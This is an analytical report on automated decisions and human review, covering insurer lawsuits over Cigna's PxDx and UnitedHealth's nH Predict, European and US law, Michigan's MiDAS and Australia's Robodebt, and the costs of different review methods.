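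Under this arrangement, approvals are automatic and a doctor is supposed to review every refusal. But in March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica figures repeated in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025).

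At an average of 1.2 seconds per case, doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials. One minute per case would have taken 5,000 hours. A doctor who pauses for a minute and then signs 50 denials with one click also averages 1.2 seconds, so the figure doesn't show that doctors looked at each case individually. Either way, this is far too little time to consider a patient's circumstances.

Cigna rejects this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, written by lawyers for both sides (Danas and Tishyevich, 2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could work quickly because specialists had already put the medical evidence into the policy. In an earlier statement that Hilton quotes, the company said that PxDx reviews happen after treatment,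 so nobody goes without care, and that most patients pay nothing extra when Cigna denies a claim. It also said that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm".

The last point is weak. Software that compares codes follows an algorithm in the ordinary sense, and whether it used AI wouldn't matter under Article 22. The argument about speed is better. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the bill lists a different one, a doctor may need very little time to confirm the mismatch. But then the doctor is only repeating the software's comparison, and a patient whose medical practice entered the wrong code needs somebody to open the file.

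#### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, federal judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case but let the rest continue. Cigna had argued that it kept its promise to have a medical director decide, because a doctor controlled PxDx. Drozd disagreed, finding that the insurance plan clearly does not let an algorithm decide just because a medical director "pushes the button".

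This is close to the European test of meaningful human involvement, although Drozd based his conclusion on the wording of a contract. He was ruling on whether the case could go ahead, so he did not establish what the doctors did.

The judge dismissed the patients' claim for the benefits themselves because they could not identify anything in their plans that required Cigna to cover the treatments. The remaining claims concern Cigna's duty to run the plans in its members' interest and California's unfair competition law, so the patients could win even if every denial was correct.

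Three of the six plaintiffs dropped out of the case over PxDx because a Cigna medical officer stated that the company had not used it to deny their claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary. They had been sure enough to sue, but they could not tell from outside the company how it had denied their claims.

By August 2026, no court had decided whether PxDx was unlawful or whether the plaintiffs could represent other patients in a class action. Lawyers for both sides proposed that the plaintiffs request a class action on 29 October 2026 and that Cigna reply in January 2027 (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026, *Joint Stipulation*). The trial was then set for 30 November 2027. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, so the court may eventually learn how long Cigna's doctors spent on claims. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

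### UnitedHealth's predicted days

The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict concerns a different kind of software. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth has used it since July 2019 for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older people.

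The lead plaintiff in the UnitedHealth lawsuit is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. They allege that the software, not a doctor, ended his cover.

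UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, told Becker's that the tool is a guide for telling families and carers what help a patient may need (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The spokesperson added that coverage decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

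The strongest evidence against this comes from internal documents obtained by the health news site STAT. Managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm predicted, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the goal probably applied to an average over many patients. If so, staff could give one patient three extra days only by giving others fewer days than predicted, and would have less freedom to depart from the algorithm than it seems.

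The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and its tool, nH Predict. This is weaker evidence because the insurer may have changed other things at the same time, and it uses the tool only for skilled nursing facilities, not for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care.

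The much-repeated "90% error rate" is even weaker evidence. It is an allegation in the lawsuit about the share of challenged denials that were reversed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to challenge a denial, so the rate is a poor estimate for the denials that went unchallenged.

#### What the Minnesota court has decided

The judge, John Tunheim, dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He allowed the breach of contract claims to proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court can examine whether the company kept that promise without applying Medicare law.

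The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. It must also disclose how it assessed and paid the staff who recommended when care should end. It does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. These are the right things to ask for, since the court can learn more about who really decides from a bonus scheme than from the code. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of employees had been involved in ending patients' cover.

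In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs also argue that members overpaid for their insurance because the price included a human review they didn't get. On this theory, even members whose care the software never cut short could have lost money. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine in response, which can bar lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator.

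*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the request for a class action. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Humana, which used the same tool, faces a similar lawsuit.

### What European law allows

A European insurer will usually rely on the contract exception in Article 22. It has a good case for automating online car insurance quotes, because customers compare prices from several companies and expect them at once. The need to automate the refusal of claims is less clear, because a claim can usually wait a day for an employee.

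The contract exception has a gap specific to insurance. If a driver damages Ana's parked car and his insurer uses software to decide her claim, the exception doesn't apply because Ana has no contract with that insurer. Without a special law, the insurer would need her explicit consent before its software could approve payment for the repair.

Germany has such a law. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act lets an insurer decide on benefits under an insurance contract by software alone in two situations:

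- The insurer grants the request.
- The insurer applies binding rules on fees for medical treatment, such as the official schedule for private doctors' bills.

In the fee cases, an insurer that doesn't pay in full must offer human intervention and a chance to contest the result. It must tell the person about these rights by the time it sends the decision. The section also allows the use of health data, with additional protective measures. It applies to services under an existing policy, so it doesn't cover software that rejects applications.

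Section 37 follows what insurers already tend to do. An insurer can pay a claim in full without involving an employee, but must involve one to refuse a claim unless the refusal only requires looking up a fee or the insurer can rely on contract or consent. Partial payment does not count as granting the request, so an insurer that automatically takes €250 off Ana's bicycle claim would have to rely on the contract exception.

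Elsewhere in the EU, the stricter conditions for health data cause insurers the most difficulty, because they apply to approvals too. A travel insurer whose software reads a hospital bill and pays it automatically breaks the law unless the customer has explicitly consented or a suitable statute allows it. It is also questionable whether prompt payment of private medical bills is a substantial public interest. If it is not, the German rule on health data would itself be open to legal challenge.

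PxDx would be hard to justify under these rules if the reporting is accurate. Doctors who sign without considering the case are not meaningfully involved, so its refusals would count as fully automated. The refusals are also based on diagnoses, which are health data. Section 37 wouldn't cover them, because whether a patient needed a test is not a question about fees.

### American laws that require a clinician

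Several American states regulate automated refusals but not automated approvals. The best-known law is California's SB 1120, passed in 2024. Carroll (2025), in a presentation to state insurance legislators, summarises its main rule as a ban on AI tools that deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision. An older California law already set the same requirement for people who review requests, and the plaintiffs suing Cigna rely on it.

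| Decision by software alone | EU, without a special law | Germany, private insurance | California, health insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a medical claim in full | Explicit consent needed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reduces a medical bill to the official fee | Explicit consent needed | Allowed, with a review on request | Not covered by the clinician rule |
| Refuses treatment as medically unnecessary | Explicit consent needed | Explicit consent needed | Not allowed |

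With the customer's explicit consent, a European insurer could let software refuse a treatment and offer a review afterwards. In California, letting software refuse a treatment would be unlawful even with consent. The Californian rule is better for a patient waiting for an operation, provided that the doctor really makes the decision.

Practice may depart from the law here. SB 1120 requires an individual decision by a clinician but sets no minimum time for it. Arizona's newer law addresses the problem more directly by requiring the insurer's medical director to exercise independent medical judgement and forbidding sole reliance on somebody else's recommendation. The National Council of Insurance Legislators, which drafts model laws for the states, has a proposal that goes beyond health insurance. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*,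 it would require a qualified human to check the accuracy of the AI's output before deciding to deny all or part of a claim. The proposal is based on a Florida bill that failed.

A regulator could use insurers' records to check compliance. One company in the NAIC survey already monitors how long its staff spend on decisions to detect automation bias.

State laws also leave out many patients. They generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most American workers who get insurance through their job, and federal law largely overrides them in Medicare Advantage. Federal rules do require a doctor or another suitable health professional to review a Medicare Advantage denial made on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. Lokken's family had to sue over the wording of a plan document because the court would not let them enforce state insurance law.

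## Whether people affected by automated decisions get human review

Few people ask for a review, even when the decision against them is wrong. The clearest figures come from Michigan, whose unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. Appeals settled 4,955 of those cases. Nobody appealed another 62,784, and when the agency later reviewed them, it withdrew about 70% of the fraud findings, according to figures in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

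British law and the EU's contract exception both rely mainly on people asking for a review.

### The steps to a review

Suppose software wrongly refuses Ana a loan. To get a person to correct the decision, she has to find out that software made it, know that she can ask for human review, understand the reason well enough to dispute it, ask before any deadline, and reach somebody who can change the result. If seven in ten of the people who reached each step completed it, only about 17 in 100 would complete all five.

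People refused by software may never learn that it made the decision, because the letter looks like any other. Sometimes the organisation doesn't treat the decision as automated either. French universities may use an algorithm to rank applicants, but legally an admissions board does the ranking, so applicants would have no reason to suspect that nobody had opened their file. Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne University received 14,777 applications for its law degree in 2018 and had about a month to rank them, or roughly 700 every working day. In *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), France's public ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, questions how much human involvement is possible at such volumes.

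People also have to know their rights. In the Dutch survey described earlier, nearly two in five residents didn't know they could ask for a human. Michigan's notices mentioned a right to appeal within 30 days. But they left out that people with a good reason could appeal later, according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

In the same notices, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid somebody, but not why it thought the person had lied. The District Court later found that MiDAS's forms didn't adequately tell people that the agency suspected them of fraud. In Australia, benefit recipients received debt calculations full of acronyms, because the department had designed the programs for its own staff. Even tribunal members had to work to understand the printouts, according to a chapter in *Automated States* (Bednarz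 and Zalnieriute, 2023).

People who have moved or stopped checking their messages miss deadlines. One Michigan claimant says the agency sent its questionnaires to an address she had left. The agency took almost $6,000 from her wages and tax refunds, and she says she learned of the fraud findings only when she tried to claim again in 2017. Another claimant had chosen electronic messages, and the agency posted its questionnaire to her online account ten months after her benefits ended. She admitted deleting the agency's emails, which was careless but not very surprising, since she was no longer claiming benefits. The state auditor found that poor notice had kept people from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

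People who ask for human review may reach someone who doesn't examine the automated decision closely, or may get the review too late. Internal reviewers in Australia often looked only for basic mistakes, such as whether the department had wrongly recorded someone as part of a couple, and spent little time on the calculation itself. In a later Michigan case, more than 23,000 people said the state's unemployment agency had demanded repayment of pandemic benefits before dealing with their protests or appeals (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA*, 2025). A judge gave final approval to a $55 million settlement in May 2025 (Ferguson, *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal*, 2025).

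### Few complaints in France

The Defender of Rights, an ombudsman, has received relatively few complaints about algorithms in public services. It believes this is because people can't see the automation and so complain about the outcome rather than the process behind it. The low number could also mean that people are satisfied.

If that is right, some complaints about algorithms are probably recorded under other subjects. A parent whose child doesn't get a school place, for example, complains about the school place, and the ombudsman's office has to investigate before anyone can tell whether software made the decision.

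In 2021 Affelnet, the platform that allocates places at upper secondary schools, rejected all of one pupil's choices. Her parents were astonished, given her grades, and asked to see the information behind the decision. They found that her school results were recorded as zero. The authority corrected the mistake. The Defender of Rights concluded that the decision had been entirely automatic, although a committee was supposed to help the regional director of education make it.

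The parents got a correction because they knew their daughter's grades and saw that something was wrong. If the entry had been slightly too low instead of zero, they might have accepted the result. The Defender of Rights warns against treating the case as isolated and suspects that the procedure has been fully automatic for many other pupils. That is plausible, but one complaint is weak evidence of how many of them received a wrong result.

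Some people may still stay silent because they are satisfied with the decision, for example when software has calculated their income tax correctly. Complaint counts don't show how often this is the reason, but an agency can investigate by re-examining decisions that nobody disputed. Sweden's Transport Agency did this with automatic learner's permits and never found an error, while Michigan's agency found tens of thousands of errors when it re-examined MiDAS decisions.

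### Michigan's MiDAS

MiDAS, a rule-based system, compared what employers said they had paid with what people had told the agency, and automatically sent a questionnaire to anyone whose figures didn't match. People had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If they didn't answer, the rules required a finding of deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person added that any mistake was unintentional. These people were accused of intending to deceive the agency, but according to the court, the software had no way to determine whether they had.

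Some of the mismatches existed only because earnings were averaged over a whole quarter. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the remaining seven. His employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, this comes to $500 a week, so he appears to have worked throughout his claim.

The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. The agency told one claimant to repay $7,095 and pay a $28,380 penalty. If people didn't pay, MiDAS arranged for the state to take their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

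Claimants could get human review by asking the agency to reconsider, then appealing to an administrative law judge, an appeals commission and the state courts. A federal appeals court relied on this in 2023 when it ruled in favour of two agency supervisors. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), the court noted that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices months or years before the state took any money. It held that the supervisors hadn't violated any clearly established law, but left open whether the notices were constitutionally adequate. The review procedure may have been defensible as written, but most people didn't use it.

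| Michigan fraud cases, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Fraud findings later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by software, no appeal | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, no appeal | 22,589 | 44% |
| Settled on appeal | 4,955 | Not stated |

#### Where the 93% comes from

News reports often give MiDAS an error rate of 93%. The figure comes from an early review in which the agency found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The review covered fewer than half of the cases the system had flagged, which totaled 53,633 by the count then in use, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

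The early cases were not a random sample, because the agency first reviewed those the software had decided alone and left those with some staff involvement until 2017. In the end, it reversed 85% of the decisions the software had made alone. If that total includes the early cases, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest of those decisions.

The 93% is the share of fraud findings that were wrong, not the share of overpayment findings. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. In others, it couldn't prove its case. It reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often didn't. Some of those people may have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency had accused them without adequate evidence.

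The number of people wrongly accused is less certain than the number of cases. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the agency puts it at about 40,000. In May 2017 the agency had used the same number for everyone whose case was under review, including people whose fraud findings it later confirmed. Its final count was 49,910 people, some with more than one case, and it reversed about 44,000 findings.

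#### How Michigan put it right

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In a settlement with claimants, the state agreed to review the old findings and suspend collection, and by August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

Compensation took much longer, with a court giving final approval to a separate $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). More than 3,000 people will share it, according to the claimants' lawyers (Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers, *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*). The settlement covers only those who lost money without a chance to be heard, so most of the people wrongly accused get nothing from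 it.

### What appeal figures leave out

Michigan also shows that appeal results are a poor guide to decisions nobody appealed. The state auditor found that only 8% of fraud findings survived appeal, according to Open Minds. The agency upheld about 30% of the findings that people didn't appeal. Applying the 8% rate to those findings would have predicted almost 58,000 reversals instead of 44,000.

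People are more likely to appeal when they know the decision is wrong and can prove it, so appealed decisions tend to be wrong more often than decisions overall. But they may be wrong less often if the people with the best cases are ill, don't speak the language well or never received the decision letter.

Let *a* be the share of decisions that people appeal, *s* the share of appeals they win and *u* the share of unappealed decisions that are wrong. If every successful appeal corrects an error and every failed one confirms a correct decision, the overall error rate is

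*as* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

In Michigan *a* was about 7% and *s* about 92%. An observer who knows only those two figures can say no more than that the error rate lies between 7% and 99%, because *u* could be anything. The agency's review put *u* at about 70%, which gives an overall rate of roughly 72%. (The auditor probably didn't look at exactly the same appeals, so this is an approximation.)

The "90% error rate" in the UnitedHealth lawsuit has the same weakness. Lenders and insurers would also have to publish which of the disputed refusals software made, and what they found when they checked undisputed ones, for their appeal figures to be useful here.

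An appeal can succeed even when the original decision was made with care. Michigan's administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency's decisions that came before them in the year to September 2016, and people often brought facts to the hearing that the agency hadn't seen. Ana's bank might reasonably refuse her loan based on her old salary, then just as reasonably approve it once she sends a new payslip. The review is as valuable to her as it would be if the first decision had been careless.

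### Australia's Robodebt

Most of the people MiDAS accused never appealed. In Australia some people did appeal and often won, but the government carried on.

The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It used annual income data from the tax office to check what benefit recipients had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software divided A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in a year and assumed she had earned A$1,000 in each, so she seemed to have failed to report A$1,000 every fortnight for six months.

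The department then asked her to explain the difference. If she didn't reply, or staff didn't accept her explanation, it raised a debt and could add a 10% "recovery fee". It took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, and used debt collectors. She had to disprove a debt the department had never proved, perhaps with payslips from a job she had left years earlier, because the scheme went back to 2010. Some people couldn't respond because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

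The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the summary of the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Some of the people the department contacted had been paid incorrectly. Some people sent in payslips or bank statements, and the department calculated their debts from their actual earnings. The court thought those people had weak claims.

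#### Why the tribunal didn't stop it

Anyone with a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where an independent member would review it. Kyrou (2024), a judge, recounts in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that between 2016 and 2022, members questioned the use of averaging in 431 first-level decisions and accepted it in about 114. People who reached the tribunal had a high success rate, but 431 decisions equal only 0.1% of the 433,000 people affected. *Automated States* gives an even lower figure, 0.05%, for the share of wrong robodebts that external review corrected.

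In March 2017 one tribunal member, Professor Carney, held that averaging was unlawful. The department concluded it had no grounds to challenge the ruling, but it didn't change its method or mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases. The tribunal didn't publish first-level decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't find out about the ruling.

The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, which usually does publish its decisions. In May 2018, someone in the department recommended against appealing one case because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department never appealed against any of the rulings it lost, and it kept using averaging on everyone else.

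The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that her staff couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The branch had 400 people, so each would have had to read about 33 a year. They had other work, but they needed to read only the decisions about averaging.

Other checks failed too. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the legislation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. An outside reviewer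 can be misled in this way because it depends on the agency for information.

The government stopped the practice only after its own Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of it were unlawful. According to the 2021 judgment, much of the hardship could have been avoided if the government had followed the tribunal's decisions or appealed against them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* now quotes the judgment to other agencies.

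#### The compensation

The government withdrew the debts, promised to refund what it had collected and paid A$112 million in the first settlement. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents about what officials had known, and the claimants went back to court. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) approved up to A$475 million more. Eligible people can either take a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000, depending on their category, or have their losses assessed individually.

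The fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, while individually assessed payments won't start until mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Only people who registered by 15 May 2026 can receive anything, so even the compensation depends on having noticed a government message and answered it in time.

### The rule and the missing official

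Both systems had two separate faults: they applied a bad rule, and nobody checked the individual case. Averaging would have been just as unlawful if an official had done it by hand. Officials who considered every file but followed instructions would have raised many of the same debts, though more slowly.

Michigan's unemployment fraud cases provide some evidence that staff involvement does not always prevent wrong decisions. Staff who handled these cases used the same decision rules as the software, including the rule that a failure to respond meant fraud. The agency later reversed 44% of the findings in cases it had referred to an investigator. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).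 In 72% of those reversals, or almost 5,000 cases, the original finding rested on a single rule that averaged wages over a quarter.

The reversal rate was still much lower with staff involvement than without it (44% against 85%). Staff involvement may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups contained different cases. The ones that went to an investigator may have had stronger evidence of fraud to begin with.

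Human review might not have protected claimants much anyway. A consulting firm, CSG, advised the agency to have examiners check the software's recommendations and to require a manager's approval when an examiner disagreed with one. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered it "too punitive on the claimant", though that reluctance may have been the most useful protection staff could offer.

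In Australia, removing people made the averaging rule more harmful. Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the cases with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. If the employer provided fortnightly figures, the officer didn't need to use an average. Robodebt removed this investigation and left recipients to find the evidence themselves.

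### Reviews that did correct errors

Reviewers corrected many errors once a case reached them. One Michigan woman was paid every two weeks and reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported the actual amount for each week, so the figures didn't match, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. She won her appeal, Northern Express reported, but it took a year and a half, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

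The agency's own mass review is the largest example. In 15% of the reversals it had made by May 2017, staff had contacted the claimant and obtained new information. In another 7.5%, the information was already on file but had arrived after the original decision. In total, staff corrected about 1,500 cases by talking to people or reading what they had sent. Because staff didn't wait for requests, they reached many people who had never appealed.

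Australia has tried to give a single successful appeal wider effect. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a new legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear path to review, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, according to its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

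Kyrou describes legislation that requires a new tribunal to publish decisions involving significant conclusions of law. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and the tribunal's president must tell ministers about systemic problems. A senior panel can issue guidance that most members must consider in similar cases. Kyrou thinks that under these rules the tribunal would have dealt with averaging by March 2017, though he concedes that the department could have avoided a ruling from the panel by offering to settle the case.

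## What human review costs

Australia's Robodebt scheme saved staff time by leaving benefit recipients to find their own old payslips. An organisation knows what it pays its reviewers, but much of the cost of a wrong decision falls on the person concerned and doesn't appear in the organisation's accounts. Even the staff savings are poorly documented. The best figures come from Sweden, where the average cost of a parental benefit decision fell from SEK 269 to SEK 197 after the Social Insurance Agency automated part of the work.

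### Why organisations automate

Suppose a loan officer costs a bank €40 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each application, or €10 per case. Once the bank has suitable software, each extra automatic decision costs almost nothing. If the software costs €500,000, the bank recovers that after 50,000 applications. A large bank may receive that many in a few months, but a small one may never do so. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that about 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data used automated decision-making in 2024, but 10% of the largest did. It attributes the gap partly to large firms' better data and technical skills.

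The ICO also names speed, scale and consistency as reasons to automate. A bank that automates its decisions doesn't have to hire more staff if applications triple in December. But automation speeds up only the work that staff used to do. A Swedish learner's permit still took 17 to 25 days on average in the years after 2014, mainly because applicants had to send in documents such as eye tests.

Some of the largest expected savings come from detecting fraud rather than from reducing staff. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimates that algorithms for detecting benefit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. Such savings are real only if the fraud accusations are correct, and most of Michigan's were wrong.

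The ICO notes that when an automated decision goes wrong, it is often individuals who suffer the delays, stress or unfair outcomes. Economists call this a negative externality, a cost that one party imposes on another. Suppose Ana needed her loan to repair the van she works with. The wrong refusal costs the bank €200 in lost profit and costs Ana €1,300 in lost earnings. The bank has a financial reason to spend at most €200 on preventing a mistake that costs the two of them €1,500. A court can make the organisation pay later, as in Australia, but the managers who chose the system may have changed jobs by then.

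### What the Swedish agencies saved

Ten of the 13 Swedish agencies in the 2020 audit said automation had saved them money, and nine had reduced the number of staff working on the automated processes. All 13 had moved resources to other work. The agencies reported this themselves, but Riksrevisionen also examined the accounts for three types of decision.

| | Parental benefit | Income tax for individuals | Learner's permits |
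|---|---|---|---|
| Automated since | 2014 | 1980s | 2010 |
| Change in total administrative cost | −23% (2013–2019) | −50% (2012–2019) | −9% (2011–2019) |
| Change in cost per decision | −27% (since automation) | −35% (2015–2019) | −31% (2011–2019) |

Costs fell in all three areas, but the Swedish National Audit Office could attribute the fall to automation only for parental benefit, where the agency had figures from before the change. The number of officials working on that benefit fell by 19%, while the number of decisions rose from 2.6 million to 3.3 million.

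The 23% is probably a better measure of the saving than the 27%, because part of the rise in decisions came from a change in how parents apply. If they now split the same leave into more applications, the cost per decision falls even if the agency saves nothing. The SEK 197 is an average over all decisions, including the 44% in which an official took part. Those decisions cost at most about SEK 448 each on average, which is what they would have cost if the automatic decisions had cost nothing.

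The agency told the auditors that the investment had paid for itself in about a year and a half, but couldn't produce documents to show it. Some officials also found the system hard to trust and redid some of its work.

The tax figures are weaker evidence, although they look more impressive. The Tax Agency's costs halved, from SEK 1.3 billion to SEK 650 million, but this happened about three decades after it automated the process. It had also moved staff from checking individuals' returns to checking companies' returns, and had changed how it recorded costs internally. The auditors couldn't find out how much each change contributed. They also concluded that the agency examined too few risky returns, so part of the saving may come from human review that no longer takes place.

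For learner's permits, nobody has comparable costs from before 2010, when county authorities handled them. About 70 people worked on permits throughout the period, while the number of cases grew by 32%. The department now depends on its software because it doesn't have enough officials to process every application by hand. When the system slowed in 2019, long queues built up. Restoring human decisions would mean recruiting and training people, so it would cost more than the annual savings in wages suggest.

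### What the British government estimated

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology assessed the law that replaced the British version of Article 22. Its assessment, *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), estimates that the law's reforms on AI and automated decisions will save businesses about £7.0 million a year, with a range of £0.7 million to £19.4 million.

Almost all of this saving is on legal advice. DSIT starts with about 835,000 businesses that use AI and personal data, and assumes that the 13% who find the regulator's guidance unclear each spend £1,278 a year on advice. It then assumes that a fifth of that advice concerns matters the reform affects, and that the reform makes a quarter of that fifth unnecessary. The saving is therefore 5% of the spending on advice, or about £64 a year for each affected business.

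DSIT acknowledges that there is little evidence for the two assumptions behind the 5%. The number of businesses is also probably too high, since the ICO estimates that only about 44,000 take automated decisions. With that number and the same assumptions, the saving would be less than £0.4 million. The £7.0 million is also not an estimate of the wages firms save by removing people from decisions. The ICO's draft lists dealing with people's requests among the costs of automation but doesn't estimate that cost. It estimates that reading the new guidance will cost each organisation £111.

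DSIT gives a cost per review only for the police, who may now review some automated decisions afterwards instead of informing the suspect. London's Metropolitan Police said an officer needs up to a minute to check whether two records are about the same person, and 15 to 30 minutes for complicated cases. At £20.66 an hour, a 15-minute review costs £5.17. The central estimate is 810 reviews a year across the UK, which would cost about £4,200.

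A one-minute review may be enough to compare two records, but not to consider a long file. The ICO's law enforcement guidance, *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, requires a reviewer to consider all the available input and output data. At £5.17 each, reviews are affordable only because there are so few cases, and a million of them would cost more than £5 million.

### Three ways to spend the money

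The following example uses invented figures. An agency's software makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, of which 2%, or 20,000, are errors that harm the applicant. Staff cost €40 an hour.

The agency could have an official spend ten minutes on every case before the decision takes effect. This prior review would cost €6.67 million. If officials catch 30% of the errors, they would correct 6,000, at about €1,111 each.

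The agency could instead review cases on request. If 5% of the people with a wrong decision and 0.2% of everyone else ask for a review, the agency receives 1,000 justified requests and 1,960 unjustified ones. Reviewing them at an hour each costs €118,400. The reviewer has more time and hears from the applicant, so suppose he or she catches 80% of the errors. The agency then corrects 800 errors at €148 each, and 19,200 wrong decisions stand.

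The agency could instead draw 1,000 decisions at random and spend an hour reviewing each. This audit would cost €40,000, and the auditors would find about 20 errors if they recognised every one. At €2,000 per error, this is the most expensive method if the errors have nothing in common. But if all 20 result from the same programming mistake, the agency can correct the program and look for everyone else the mistake affected.

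Repairing the old decisions costs money, as Danish municipalities found after the error in their welfare software. If the agency can identify the affected cases and spends an hour on each, the audit and repairs together cost about €840,000, or €42 per error, plus the programmers' fees.

| Method | Cost | Errors corrected | Cost per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review of every case | €6,670,000 | 6,000 | €1,111 |
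| Review on request | €118,400 | 800 | €148 |
| Random audit, unrelated errors | €40,000 | 20 | €2,000 |
| Random audit, one shared cause | €840,000 | 20,000 | €42 |

For the first three rows, the cost per correction is

cost of one review ÷ (share of reviewed cases that are wrong × catch rate).

Prior review is expensive because officials check every file and 98% are in order. About a third of the cases reviewed on request are wrong, so although each of these reviews takes six times as long, an hour of an official's time corrects about three times as many errors as in prior review.

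### When each method is best

The case for prior review depends heavily on what share of the errors officials catch. Each correction would cost €370 if they caught 90% of the errors and €6,667 if they caught 5%. Shorter reviews don't necessarily make corrections cheaper. A one-minute check of every case would cost only €667,000, but if it caught 2% of the errors, each correction would cost €1,667.

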